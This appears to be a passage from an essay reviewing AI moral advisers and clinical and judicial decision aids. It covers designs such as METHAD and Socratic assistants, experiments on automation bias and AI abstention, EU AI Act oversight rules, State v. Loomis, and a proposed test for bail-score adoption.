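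Lara and Deckers doubt that many users would go to this trouble. Once users have chosen their values, they only have to accept or reject each answer, and they may be reluctant to question values that a reliable machine seems to support. Klincewicz (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Means to Moral Enhancement*, worries instead that Savulescu and Maslen's adviser would be too weak to guide behaviour, and proposes a machine that presents arguments from theories such as Kantianism and utilitarianism. In most experiments, verdicts without reasons have persuaded people about as well as verdicts with reasons, so too little influence seems the smaller of the two dangers.

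### Predicting a considered judgement

This kind of adviser depends on people knowing their own principles. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg think people are better at saying which features of a patient matter than how much each one matters. They would therefore estimate those weights from a person's choices in hundreds of difficult cases, then correct the resulting model for ignorance, confusion and bias.

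One argument is that people already accept that influences such as ignorance and confusion lead to errors, at least when they criticise others. On this view, if a model can predict what someone would judge without these influences, its prediction is evidence of what that person really values. Researchers could measure the effect of ignorance by giving participants different amounts of information and seeing how their answers change. They could measure confusion by checking whether a patient characteristic gains influence over answers only when patients differ in many ways at once.

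The doctor would still decide. A recommendation from the model that matched the doctor's judgement would justify more confidence in that judgement, and one that differed would be a reason to reconsider or, if there was time, to ask an ethics committee.

Suppose the doctor's past choices give weights of 0.4 for each child, 0.05 for each percentage point of survival gained and 0.6 for being a familiar patient. Ben gets 0.8 for his children and 0.6 for familiarity, while Anna gets 0.5 for the ten extra points she would gain. The prediction depends on which of these influences the designers remove as errors:

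| Influences removed | Log odds of choosing Ben | Chance of choosing Ben |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.8 + 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.9 | 71% |
| familiarity | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 | 57% |
| familiarity and children | −0.5 | 38% |

Removing familiarity as a factor is easy to defend, because most doctors would admit that counting it is favouritism. Removing the weight given to children is harder to defend. In the surveys that Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg describe, almost everyone agreed that urgency should count and race should not, but people disagreed about dependents. A doctor's choices alone can't show whether the doctor would stand by giving weight to children or be embarrassed to discover it. Removing that weight would replace the doctor's values with the designers' in the first case and would be a correction in the second.

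When familiarity is the only factor removed, the model predicts that the doctor would choose Ben, although the doctor's stated principle of saving the most lives favours Anna. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg hope that corrected predictions will reflect people's "deeply-held values rather than their fleeting foibles". But a habit of favouring parents could be a deeply held value or a foible, and so could a principle that someone entered into a program.

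### Asking questions without giving a verdict

Lara and Deckers want the doctor to become better at moral reasoning, which they think requires practice. Their proposed assistant is modelled on Socrates, who questioned people's definitions instead of supplying his own. The user proposes an answer, the assistant tests it and the user decides. The assistant checks facts, asks what words mean, points out contradictions, mentions other views and warns users when they are too tired or hungry to think well. Lara's *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2021) develops the design as a chatbot called SocrAI.

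The doctor might first say that Ben should get the ventilator because he is more likely to survive. The assistant could point out that he is also more likely to survive without it, and ask whether the doctor cares about Ben's chance of survival or how much the ventilator would improve it. It could then ask whether the doctor would choose Ben if they had never met, and whether having children should count for every patient. After answering these questions, the doctor could reasonably choose either patient.

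This conversation would take time that neither patient may have, so the assistant seems better suited to training or writing a triage policy than to a decision at 3 a.m. Its choice of questions could also influence the doctor's answer. If it questioned the weight given to children but not the weight given to survival, it would push the doctor towards Anna without recommending her. Volkman and Gabriels (2023) point out in *AI Moral Enhancement* that having the assistant test whether a judgement is ethically plausible, as Lara and Deckers want, also brings moral content into a supposedly neutral system.

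Lara and Deckers expect people to trust such an assistant more than a human, because people know that humans are biased and weak-willed. But in the University of Kent research, published by Simon Myers and Jim Everett in 2025, people preferred human advisers. Participants also expected AI advisers to be more utilitarian, meaning more willing to harm some people for a better overall result, and they distrusted advisers who gave utilitarian advice. A doctor told to choose Anna might therefore see the answer as typical of a machine, even if it followed from the doctor's own principle. The doctor might still follow it, since people in other experiments have followed moral advice despite low trust.

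### METHAD, a prototype for hospital ethics

Most of these proposals have not been built, but Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022) describe a working prototype they built, METHAD, in *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*. It advises on whether to give a patient a treatment. The user enters up to 20 facts, such as how much longer the patient might live and whether they can make their own decisions. A network of weighted connections combines these facts into scores for beneficence, nonmaleficence and autonomy, and then into a recommendation from 0 (strongly against treatment) to 1 (strongly in favour).

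METHAD learned its weights from 69 cases, mostly from published collections. Where a source gave no answer, the researchers' own ethics team decided what a hospital ethics committee would most likely recommend. The program agreed with the expected answer in 92% of the cases used to train it and 75% of the cases held back for testing. These figures measure how well it imitates ethicists, so they can't show whether it would improve on the ethicists' judgement.

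An early version of METHAD too strongly favoured treating competent patients who had refused life-saving care, because many of its training cases paired a large medical benefit with a recommendation to treat. The researchers added more examples in which the patient's wishes were decisive. They could correct the program only because they already had a view about when a refusal should prevail.

METHAD leaves out the fourth principle, justice, because people and countries disagree about how to distribute healthcare fairly. It assesses each patient separately. Since a ventilator would greatly help both Anna and Ben, METHAD would probably recommend one for each, assuming they both wanted one. Meier and colleagues suggest that machines might one day replace human ethical decisions in emergencies that require more decisions than people can make. But in such emergencies patients often compete for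 the same treatment, and a system without a principle of justice could not decide who should get it.

Critics have questioned both the method and the need for it. The bioethicist Craig Klugman told Relias Media for *Artificial Intelligence Soon Could Transform the Field of Clinical Ethics* that a human trying to save money would notice when the policy was leaving patients to die, but an AI could not check itself this way. METHAD doesn't try to save money, but it has a similar weakness because it can't consider anything outside its 20 inputs. *Bioethics Artificial Intelligence Advisory (BAIA)*, which describes a newer system, criticises METHAD directly for missing the details of a case and the stories that patients and families tell. Sauerbrei, Hallowell and Kerasidou (2022) called METHAD "A Technically Sweet Solution to a Non-Problem" in the title of their commentary.

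In METHAD's defence, its weights are visible, so a doctor who rejects a recommendation can say which consideration the program weighted too heavily. That may be harder with a colleague's intuition. Meier also told Relias Media that the team did not aim to build a product to replace human decisions.

The wider debate has involved little testing. *Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?* (2023) reviews 44 publications, only one of which was based on empirical research. Most of them discuss METHAD or a proposed tool for predicting patients' preferences.

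### Understanding and moral skill

Someone who defers to good moral advice may end up with a true belief without understanding why it is true. In *Rage Against the Authority Machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai compare telling a friend that it is raining with pointing at the window so the friend can see the rain. They draw on the philosopher Alison Hills, who argues that people who understand why it is wrong to steal from a friend can apply the reason to new cases of theft, while people who have only been told that it is wrong may not know what to do. Another philosopher, Sarah McGrath, has asked why it seems odd to defer to an expert about right and wrong but not about ordinary facts.

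A defender of AI advice could reply that Anna and Ben need a good decision tonight, whether or not the doctor understands it. Doctors already follow triage protocols they did not write. This is fair if the advice is good, but people who defer to it will find it hard to notice when it is bad. The health professionals in the Dutch triage simulation, for example, did not realise that the advice they followed came from people without medical training.

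Landes, Voinea and Uszkai conclude that AI should inspire people to think instead of acting as an authority, and they favour the Socratic design. But they accept that much depends on how people treat the output. "Are you sure you want the steak?" can be an order phrased as a question, and a blunt recommendation can lead someone to think. For example, a doctor who reads "give it to Anna" and works out why gains understanding from the recommendation.

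Shannon Vallor objects that moral skills weaken without practice. People learn to notice what matters in a situation by repeatedly deciding for themselves. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai compare this to how people who constantly use satellite navigation lose their sense of direction. If the adviser then fails, its users may be worse at moral reasoning than before they had it. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg reply that the danger is exaggerated, that designers can reduce it, and that fewer moral mistakes would outweigh it. They give no evidence for these claims, though the surgeon in their example would at least form a judgement before consulting the model.

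Vallor also thinks moral skill is valuable in itself. If she is right, fewer mistakes would not fully make up for losing it, though they might for a skill like map-reading.

Another objection is that a system built on people's present values could fix those values in place. Lara and Deckers point out that many people in the nineteenth century accepted views about slavery and women that few would defend now. A machine that enforced the values of that time would have made them harder to challenge. Individuals change their minds much faster, and Keswani and colleagues found that they sometimes do so within a single interview. A medic's profile in a programme like In the Moment could therefore soon be out of date.

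Giubilini and Savulescu answer that surprising advice prompts people to revise their principles. But *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (2024), which they co-wrote, concedes that proposals like theirs disregarded how often values change and how often people fail to recognise their own. Remeasuring users' values each year would help, unless the adviser had already influenced their answers.

### Responsibility and public reasons

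If the doctor follows the adviser and Ben dies, the doctor can say that the system recommended it, and the designers can say that the doctor decided. A hospital could make the doctor answerable for the choice and the supplier answerable for errors in the software. That would be fair only if the doctor had enough time and information to disagree. This arrangement would not work if the system made the decision itself, because nobody at the bedside could have chosen differently.

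Ben's family might also ask why he did not get the ventilator. If the doctor says that Anna stood to gain more from it, they could ask whether the estimates were right or argue that his children should have counted. Answering only that "the system chose Anna" would give them nothing to challenge. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg agree that people deserve to know the reasons for decisions that affect their lives, so they want models built from features that people recognise as reasons. But a doctor also has to be willing to defend the reason, and one who copies a paragraph from a chatbot into the patient's record may be recording an explanation that nobody believes.

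An adviser based on the user's own principles seems least suited to public decisions. Savulescu and Maslen value pluralism in private life, where someone buying eggs can follow whatever values they like. But if every judge had a personal adviser, a defendant's freedom would still depend on which judge heard the case, and this pluralism could lead to unequal treatment. Each judge's priorities would also carry the added authority of a computer's advice.

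Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose a public version of their method, called "artificial improved democracy". It would combine models of many people's judgements, corrected for ignorance and bias. This would give the public a say, but it is unclear which of several ways of combining the models is best. Whoever decided what counted as bias would also have considerable power over the result. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg accept that basing policy on idealised public views would be controversial.

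### What experiments could settle

Many of these disputes combine a factual question with a moral one:

| Dispute | What an experiment could find out | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing people with a consistent system | whether it treats similar patients alike more often than doctors do | which patients are similar in the ways that matter |
| Deference | whether people given only verdicts do worse on new cases than people who worked through the reasons | whether understanding matters when it changes no decision |
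| Loss of skill | whether doctors reason less well alone after a year with an adviser | whether better decisions would make up for the loss |
| Fixed values | whether users revise their principles less often than other people | which revisions are progress |
| Responsibility | whom people blame, and whether doctors check advice more carefully when they are answerable | who deserves the blame |

To test Vallor's warning that moral skill may decline, researchers need a measure that doesn't assume the right answer to each case. They could record whether doctors notice relevant facts, treat similar cases alike and can explain any exceptions. A doctor could score well on all of these and still have bad values, but a fall in scores would support the warning.

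### When a change of judgement is an improvement

One way to define improvement is by the person's own standards. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest that if people change their answer after learning something they consider relevant, the new judgement is better, or at least closer to their real values. By this standard, the doctor's judgement improves if the doctor switches to Anna after noticing that Ben has a 30% chance without the ventilator, or realises that familiarity was affecting the choice and rejects that influence. Switching because a chatbot sounded confident does not meet this standard, even if Anna was the right choice.

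Asking people afterwards whether they approve of a change in their moral views isn't enough to show that it was an improvement. Someone whom a chatbot has persuaded to care less about liberty will probably approve of that change. Giubilini and Savulescu discuss this as the "bootstrapping problem", in which people have to use their moral views to assess those same views.

A partial solution is to ask people in advance which reasons for changing their mind they would accept. Most would accept a new fact or a contradiction in their own views, and few would accept tiredness or the order in which they saw the information. Researchers could later tell them what had changed their judgement and see whether they kept the new judgement. If a judge learned that seeing a risk score had lowered their threshold for detention, and then went back to the old threshold, the judge would have rejected the change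 by their own standard.

Advice that can move people in either direction deserves particular suspicion. In the trolley experiments, people's answers tended to follow whichever advice they read. If the dilemma has a right answer, the advice led some people away from it.

An official's own approval of a change in their moral views is not enough to justify acting on it. A judge might decide after careful reflection that liberty matters less than they had thought, and never regret it. Acting on that view could still be wrong, because the law limits which considerations count and the public is entitled to contest how officials balance them. Green and Chen's concern about policy changing without debate applies even if every judge is happy with the new balance.

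Some philosophers would reject both standards because they believe that moral claims can be true whatever individuals or governments think. On this view, a slave owner who came to oppose slavery improved, even if the law allowed slavery and his earlier self would have rejected every reason for the change. An experiment could show that an AI had changed his mind, but calling the change an improvement requires a moral argument that slavery is wrong.

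## Ways to give advice without displacing the user's judgement

People can agree that officials should not change their priorities by accident, even if they disagree about which changes of judgement are improvements. Several designs might prevent accidental changes by adjusting when advice appears, what it contains or what the user has to do with it.

| Design | What the user does, in order | Evidence so far |
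|---|---|---|
| Own judgement first | judges the case, sees the advice, decides | mostly factual tasks |
| Prediction only | sees an estimate, judges what to do about it, decides | factual and moral tasks |
| Both sides | sees the considerations for each option, judges, decides | factual tasks only |
| Value label | sees the advice and the priorities behind it, judges, decides | moral tasks, but indirect |
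| Abstention | sees advice in some cases and judges the others alone | factual tasks only |
| Reasons for every decision | sees the advice, decides, explains the choice either way | little direct evidence |

### Recording the user's judgement first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of making people think before they follow an AI. They showed 199 members of the public pictures of meals and asked them to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then choose a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested and explained answers, but it identified the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion at once. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see it.

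The table shows what people did when the AI had the wrong ingredient:

| | Chose the right ingredient | Followed the AI | Made another mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | – | – |
| Suggestion shown at once | 8% | 64% | 27% |
| One of the three "think first" designs | 27% | 48% | 26% |

The "think first" designs helped, but their users still did much worse on these meals than people with no AI. Across all the meals, they found the right ingredient about as often as people who saw the suggestion at once (57% and 56%), probably because they also followed good advice less. Buçinca and colleagues found no clear difference between the three designs, so the benefit may come from any pause rather than from answering first. Participants found these designs more complex, and people who enjoy mental effort gained more from them.

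Experts may not be much better protected. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made their own estimates before they saw an AI's. Their average weight of advice was still 0.51, well above the 0.2 to 0.3 common in advice experiments, and time pressure increased it.

Both of these were factual tasks. Results from moral tasks are mixed. AI feedback had no clear effect on people who had already made ten kidney choices, but many of Wolff's participants and the military cadets changed decisions they had already made. Recording a first judgement still lets an agency see how often advice changes decisions and in which direction. The main drawback is the time it takes. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Swaroop and colleagues in which people under time pressure were faster, and about as accurate, when they saw the AI's recommendation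 before deciding.

### Giving a prediction without a recommendation

The best evidence for leaving out the recommendation comes from *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022). The researchers gave 438 clinicians and 516 other people summaries of calls to a fictional crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency. Participants chose whether to send medical help or the police, and were told to send the police only if they thought he might turn violent. The decision is partly moral, because medics may be in danger if he is violent and the police may endanger him if he isn't.

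Without AI advice, the man's race and religion made no clear difference to whether participants chose to call the police. The researchers then trained a language model to suggest calling the police more often for Black or Muslim men. Some participants read that the model recommended calling the police, while others read only that it had flagged the call for risk of violence.

Clinicians who saw the biased model's recommendations had 1.54 times the odds of calling the police for a Black man as for a white man. When the model's advice appeared as a flag instead, the ratio was 1.12, which is not clearly different from 1. The drop between those ratios could be due to chance, but the flag clearly had less influence overall. The biased model's advice to call the police multiplied clinicians' odds of doing so by 2.82 as a recommendation and by 0.87 as a flag. The flag also weakened the effect of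 good advice. An unbiased model's advice to call the police multiplied the odds by 2.74 as a recommendation and by 1.57 as a flag.

Adam and colleagues did not ask participants how violent they thought each man was. The recommendation may have changed those estimates or how participants weighed the two dangers, or participants may have simply followed it.

Leaving out the recommendation may make people less accurate on a factual task. Mastrianni and colleagues asked 35 trauma clinicians whether simulated patients needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. An AI summary of the patient's condition did not clearly improve their accuracy. When the AI also gave a risk prediction and a recommendation, the odds of a correct decision were 1.80 times those with no AI, even though a quarter of the recommendations were wrong. However, the difference between the two kinds of support could be due to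 chance. In about a third of the decisions with a recommendation, clinicians had moved on before it appeared, so the recommendation may explain only part of the gain.

Some of the clinicians worried that ignoring a recommendation could have legal consequences. Giving them only a prediction would reduce that pressure. One surgeon objected that many such decisions "are based on values and not data".

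Predictions also reflect values. *Owning Decisions* argues that systems which only describe a case can still favour certain goals, and uses COMPAS as an example of a tool that makes no explicit recommendation. In Green and Chen's loan experiment, participants shown a risk score without a recommendation made more cautious decisions at the same estimated risk. Removing the recommendation addresses the pressure to comply, but leaves the user with only a risk score.

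### Showing both sides and labelling the values

One remedy is to show estimates for both sides of the decision. A bail screen could show the judge that, of 100 defendants like this one, about 20 would be arrested again if released, and also show how many would lose a job or a home if detained.

There is little evidence on whether these methods work. Mastrianni and colleagues describe a wider move towards "evaluative AI", which helps people test their own ideas instead of giving them an answer. They cite a nutrition experiment in which people learned more when an AI gave only explanations than when they had no AI, but learned nothing extra when it gave recommendations after they had decided. That task was factual, so the result may not apply to moral judgements such as weighing liberty against safety.

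The designer still decides which considerations to list, in what order and with what figures. Good figures for the harm of detention may not exist, and a precise number could draw attention away from a vague one beside it. It also matters that no verdict follows the list, because the language models that Chandak and colleagues tested usually mentioned most of the principles at stake but kept favouring the same ones.

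A value label keeps the recommendation but states its priorities. A label on Arizona's 2015 framework could have stated that the framework treated one step up the scale for missed court dates as equal to one step up the scale for new arrests. A label on the UK's liver score could state that the score ignores survival after five years. Anyone can check these statements against the formulas.

Labelling a language model is harder. A hospital could test the model on cases where values conflict and report, for example, that it gives less weight to patients' wishes than most doctors do. But the priorities that Chandak and colleagues measured depended partly on who had annotated the cases. The wording of a question can also change the priorities reflected in a model's answers, so one label might not cover every use.

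Even an accurate label may not protect the user's judgement. Participants in a study by Krügel and colleagues followed an algorithm's advice although they knew it had learned from convicted criminals. A label may be more useful to people who choose a system and have time to compare its priorities with the agency's policy than to a doctor who sees it at the end of a shift.

### Letting the system abstain

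A system could also give no advice in some cases, such as when its prediction is uncertain or when people disagree about what is right. Users would then have to judge those cases alone. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, October 2026) reports how people respond to an adviser that sometimes abstains.

The analysis covers 455 people who each made eight decisions about personal finance, such as how to invest or pay off debts. They chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their choice. For one group the AI always gave advice. For the other it showed "No advice available" in two of the third to sixth decisions, chosen at random. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers measured how often people switched to the option it recommended:

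| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their financial skills highly (top 30%) | 38% | 53% |
| Everyone else | 73% | 68% |

The fall from 73% to 68% could be due to chance. The evidence for the rise among confident users is stronger, and the rise seems to come from preventing a decline. When their first answer was wrong, confident users who always received advice became less likely to accept it over time, while those whose adviser sometimes abstained did not.

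Wolczynski and colleagues estimate that the reduced effort of dealing with advice explains only about 2 of the 15 percentage points, even though they say it accounts for this result. Confident users did report less effort with the abstaining adviser.

The experiment used only factual tasks, in which some options were better than others by accepted financial principles, and its advice was always sound, so more influence was harmless or helpful. In a moral dilemma the same effect might be a problem, because judges and doctors tend to be confident, and an adviser that sometimes abstains could influence them more when it does give advice. Abstaining protects the user's judgement in the cases where the system is silent, but not necessarily in the cases where it gives advice.

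### Advice and the willingness to say "I don't know"

People also need to be able to abstain. A doctor who can't decide between two patients might consult a colleague, call an ethics committee or toss a coin. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, July 2026) reports five experiments on whether AI advice makes people less likely to admit that they don't know.

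A total of 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that the AI they used nearly always got wrong. In the last three experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table gives the share of questions that people declined:

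| Experiment | People | No money at stake: without AI | With AI | Money at stake: without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 314 | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| Repeat with prepared AI answers | 310 | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| Money and confidence ratings added | 812 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Reminders about the money | 843 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| AI answer shown automatically | 853 | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

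With no money at stake, people without AI answered 27.5% of questions correctly, while people with AI answered 9.2% correctly. In the experiment that measured confidence, average confidence rose from 30 out of 100 without AI to 76 with it. Putting money at stake led people with AI to ask it less often and answer more accurately, but they still declined to answer far fewer questions than people without it.

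Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible reliance on a good tool, because the tool was usually wrong. But participants didn't know that the researchers had picked questions to make it fail. Someone who believes they have just learned the answer has no reason to say "I don't know", so the result may mostly show misplaced trust.

These were factual questions with right answers. A doctor may know everything about two patients and still not know who should get the ventilator, and advice might remove that kind of doubt more or less easily than doubt about facts. This is worth testing because language models rarely express indecision about kidney patients, while people often do. A triage screen could offer "ask for a second opinion" next to the two patients' names, and the hospital could check whether staff choose it less often once advice appears.

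### Explaining agreement as well as overrides

A rule that requires a written justification only for overrides, as in Poland's job centres, makes overriding the tool more burdensome than following it. The judge in the earlier examples has a threshold of 4 / 10 = 0.40. If writing a justification is as unwelcome to that judge as 0.5 units of harm, requiring one only for overrides moves the threshold to (4 + 0.5) / 10 = 0.45 when the tool recommends release and (4 − 0.5) / 10 = 0.35 when it recommends detention. Requiring one for every decision adds the same burden to both choices, so the threshold returns to 0.40.

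This is a good argument for equal treatment, but there is little direct evidence for it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a later study of people writing with AI, lists giving reasons for acceptance or rejection among the methods that reduce overreliance. It also credits an earlier experiment, apparently Buçinca and colleagues', with showing that people rely less on AI when they have to consider why it might be wrong. But none of the three designs Buçinca and colleagues reported required people to do this.

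The drawbacks of requiring reasons are clearer. Mastrianni and colleagues cite a study in which eye doctors disliked having to justify certain decisions because it added steps to their work. People who must give a reason for every decision may also start pasting in standard ones. This is easy when the AI explains its advice, and the cadets often repeated their assistant's reason as their own. Copying would be harder if people had to give their reason before seeing the explanation, or give the strongest argument against the option they chose.

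### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system gives information or recommendations for a human decision.

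These rules do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) amended the Act before then. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Annex III includes systems that help judges apply the law, assess people for public benefits or sort emergency patients. A simple points table such as the PSA may fall outside the Act's definition of AI.

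Delays in writing technical standards were one reason for the postponement. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had been published. It covers how organisations manage quality, so companies still have no official standard for effective oversight. A separate ban on some predictions of whether a person will commit a crime has applied since February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*.

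In the United States, the best-known rule comes from *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Eric Loomis objected that a judge had used his COMPAS risk scores in sentencing him. The court allowed such use but required a written warning in any pre-sentence report that contains the scores. The warning must tell judges that:

- the company keeps its method secret, so nobody can see how it weighs the factors
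- the scores describe groups of offenders, not the particular person
- some studies have questioned whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk
- nobody had yet checked the tool's accuracy on Wisconsin's own population
- its makers designed it for decisions by prison and probation authorities, not for sentencing

The court also ruled that a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that judges must give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

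### Why a warning can miss a change in values

All five warnings are about where the score comes from and how far to trust it. A judge who takes them seriously will rely less on the score when estimating risk. But suppose that seeing the score has also made misconduct feel worse to the judge and so lowered the judge's threshold from 0.40 to 0.32, as in the first example of a changed value weight. Even if the warnings lead the judge to ignore the score and return to an estimate of 0.35, the judge will still jail the defendant, because 0.35 is above the new threshold.

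Article 14 has a similar gap. A judge who knows about automation bias may check a risk score carefully, but can find it accurate and still care more about risk than before. The power to override helps only people who disagree with the output, and someone whose priorities have moved towards it will not want to override it. In Adam and colleagues' study, participants all had the final say, but the biased recommendations still changed whom they sent the police to.

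Warning people about a change in their values would be more direct, but they may not be able to act on the warning, because people are poor judges of how much advice has influenced them and no single case would reveal the change.

The duty in *Loomis* to give independent reasons is more promising than the warnings, because an appeal court or researcher could compare a judge's reasons over many cases and ask why, for example, "public safety" appeared twice as often after a tool was introduced. But judges can give familiar reasons for decisions they reached in another way, so agencies need a measure that does not depend on people's accounts of their own reasoning.

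### A test before adoption

Courts considering a bail score could recruit the judges and bail officers who would use it and randomly assign them to three groups. One group would work without the tool, another would see only the score, and the third would see the score, the recommendation and any safeguards the courts planned to use.

Everyone would first decide 40 written cases alone, to show how strict each person was at the start. For the next four weeks, they would decide 40 cases a week under their assigned conditions. Two weeks after the last session, all three groups would return to decide new cases without the tool. They would first decide 40 ordinary files, then go back and estimate the risk in each, so that the estimates could not affect the decisions. Finally, they would decide 40 cases that give the risk and the effects of detention as facts.

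| Measure | How to collect it | What a difference from the group without the tool would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Risk estimates | average and spread of the estimates for the ordinary files | people's beliefs about risk have changed |
| Decision threshold | the stated risk at which a person is as likely to detain as to release | the weight given to safety or liberty has changed |
| Private view | a confidential question during the four weeks about what would be right if nobody could be blamed | a wider gap between this and the official decision points to compliance |
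| Indecision | how often people ask for a hearing or a second opinion | people have become more or less willing to admit doubt |

The stated-risk cases have to come last because they make everyone think about risk, even people who have never seen a score. The group without the tool shows how much answers change over time without it. The courts should also follow Wolczynski and colleagues' advice on pilot studies and report results separately for more and less confident users, since opposite effects could cancel out in the average.

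If personal thresholds have a standard deviation of 0.12, the test would need about 90 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.05. Few courts have that many judges, so most would have to run the test jointly or accept that it could detect only larger shifts. Judges deciding written cases don't risk a newspaper scandal, so the test would probably underestimate compliance. After adopting the tool, courts could continue to withhold it in a random share of real cases, as Dane County did.

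The courts should decide in advance how large a shift they would accept, and publish that figure. Lowering the threshold from 0.40 to 0.35 would send 600 more people to jail each year if 6% of 10,000 annual defendants have an estimated risk between those values. If the threshold moved only in the group that saw recommendations, the courts could adopt the score without the recommendations. If it moved in both groups, they could add information about the harm of detention and run the test again, or ask the legislature whether it wants the stricter policy.
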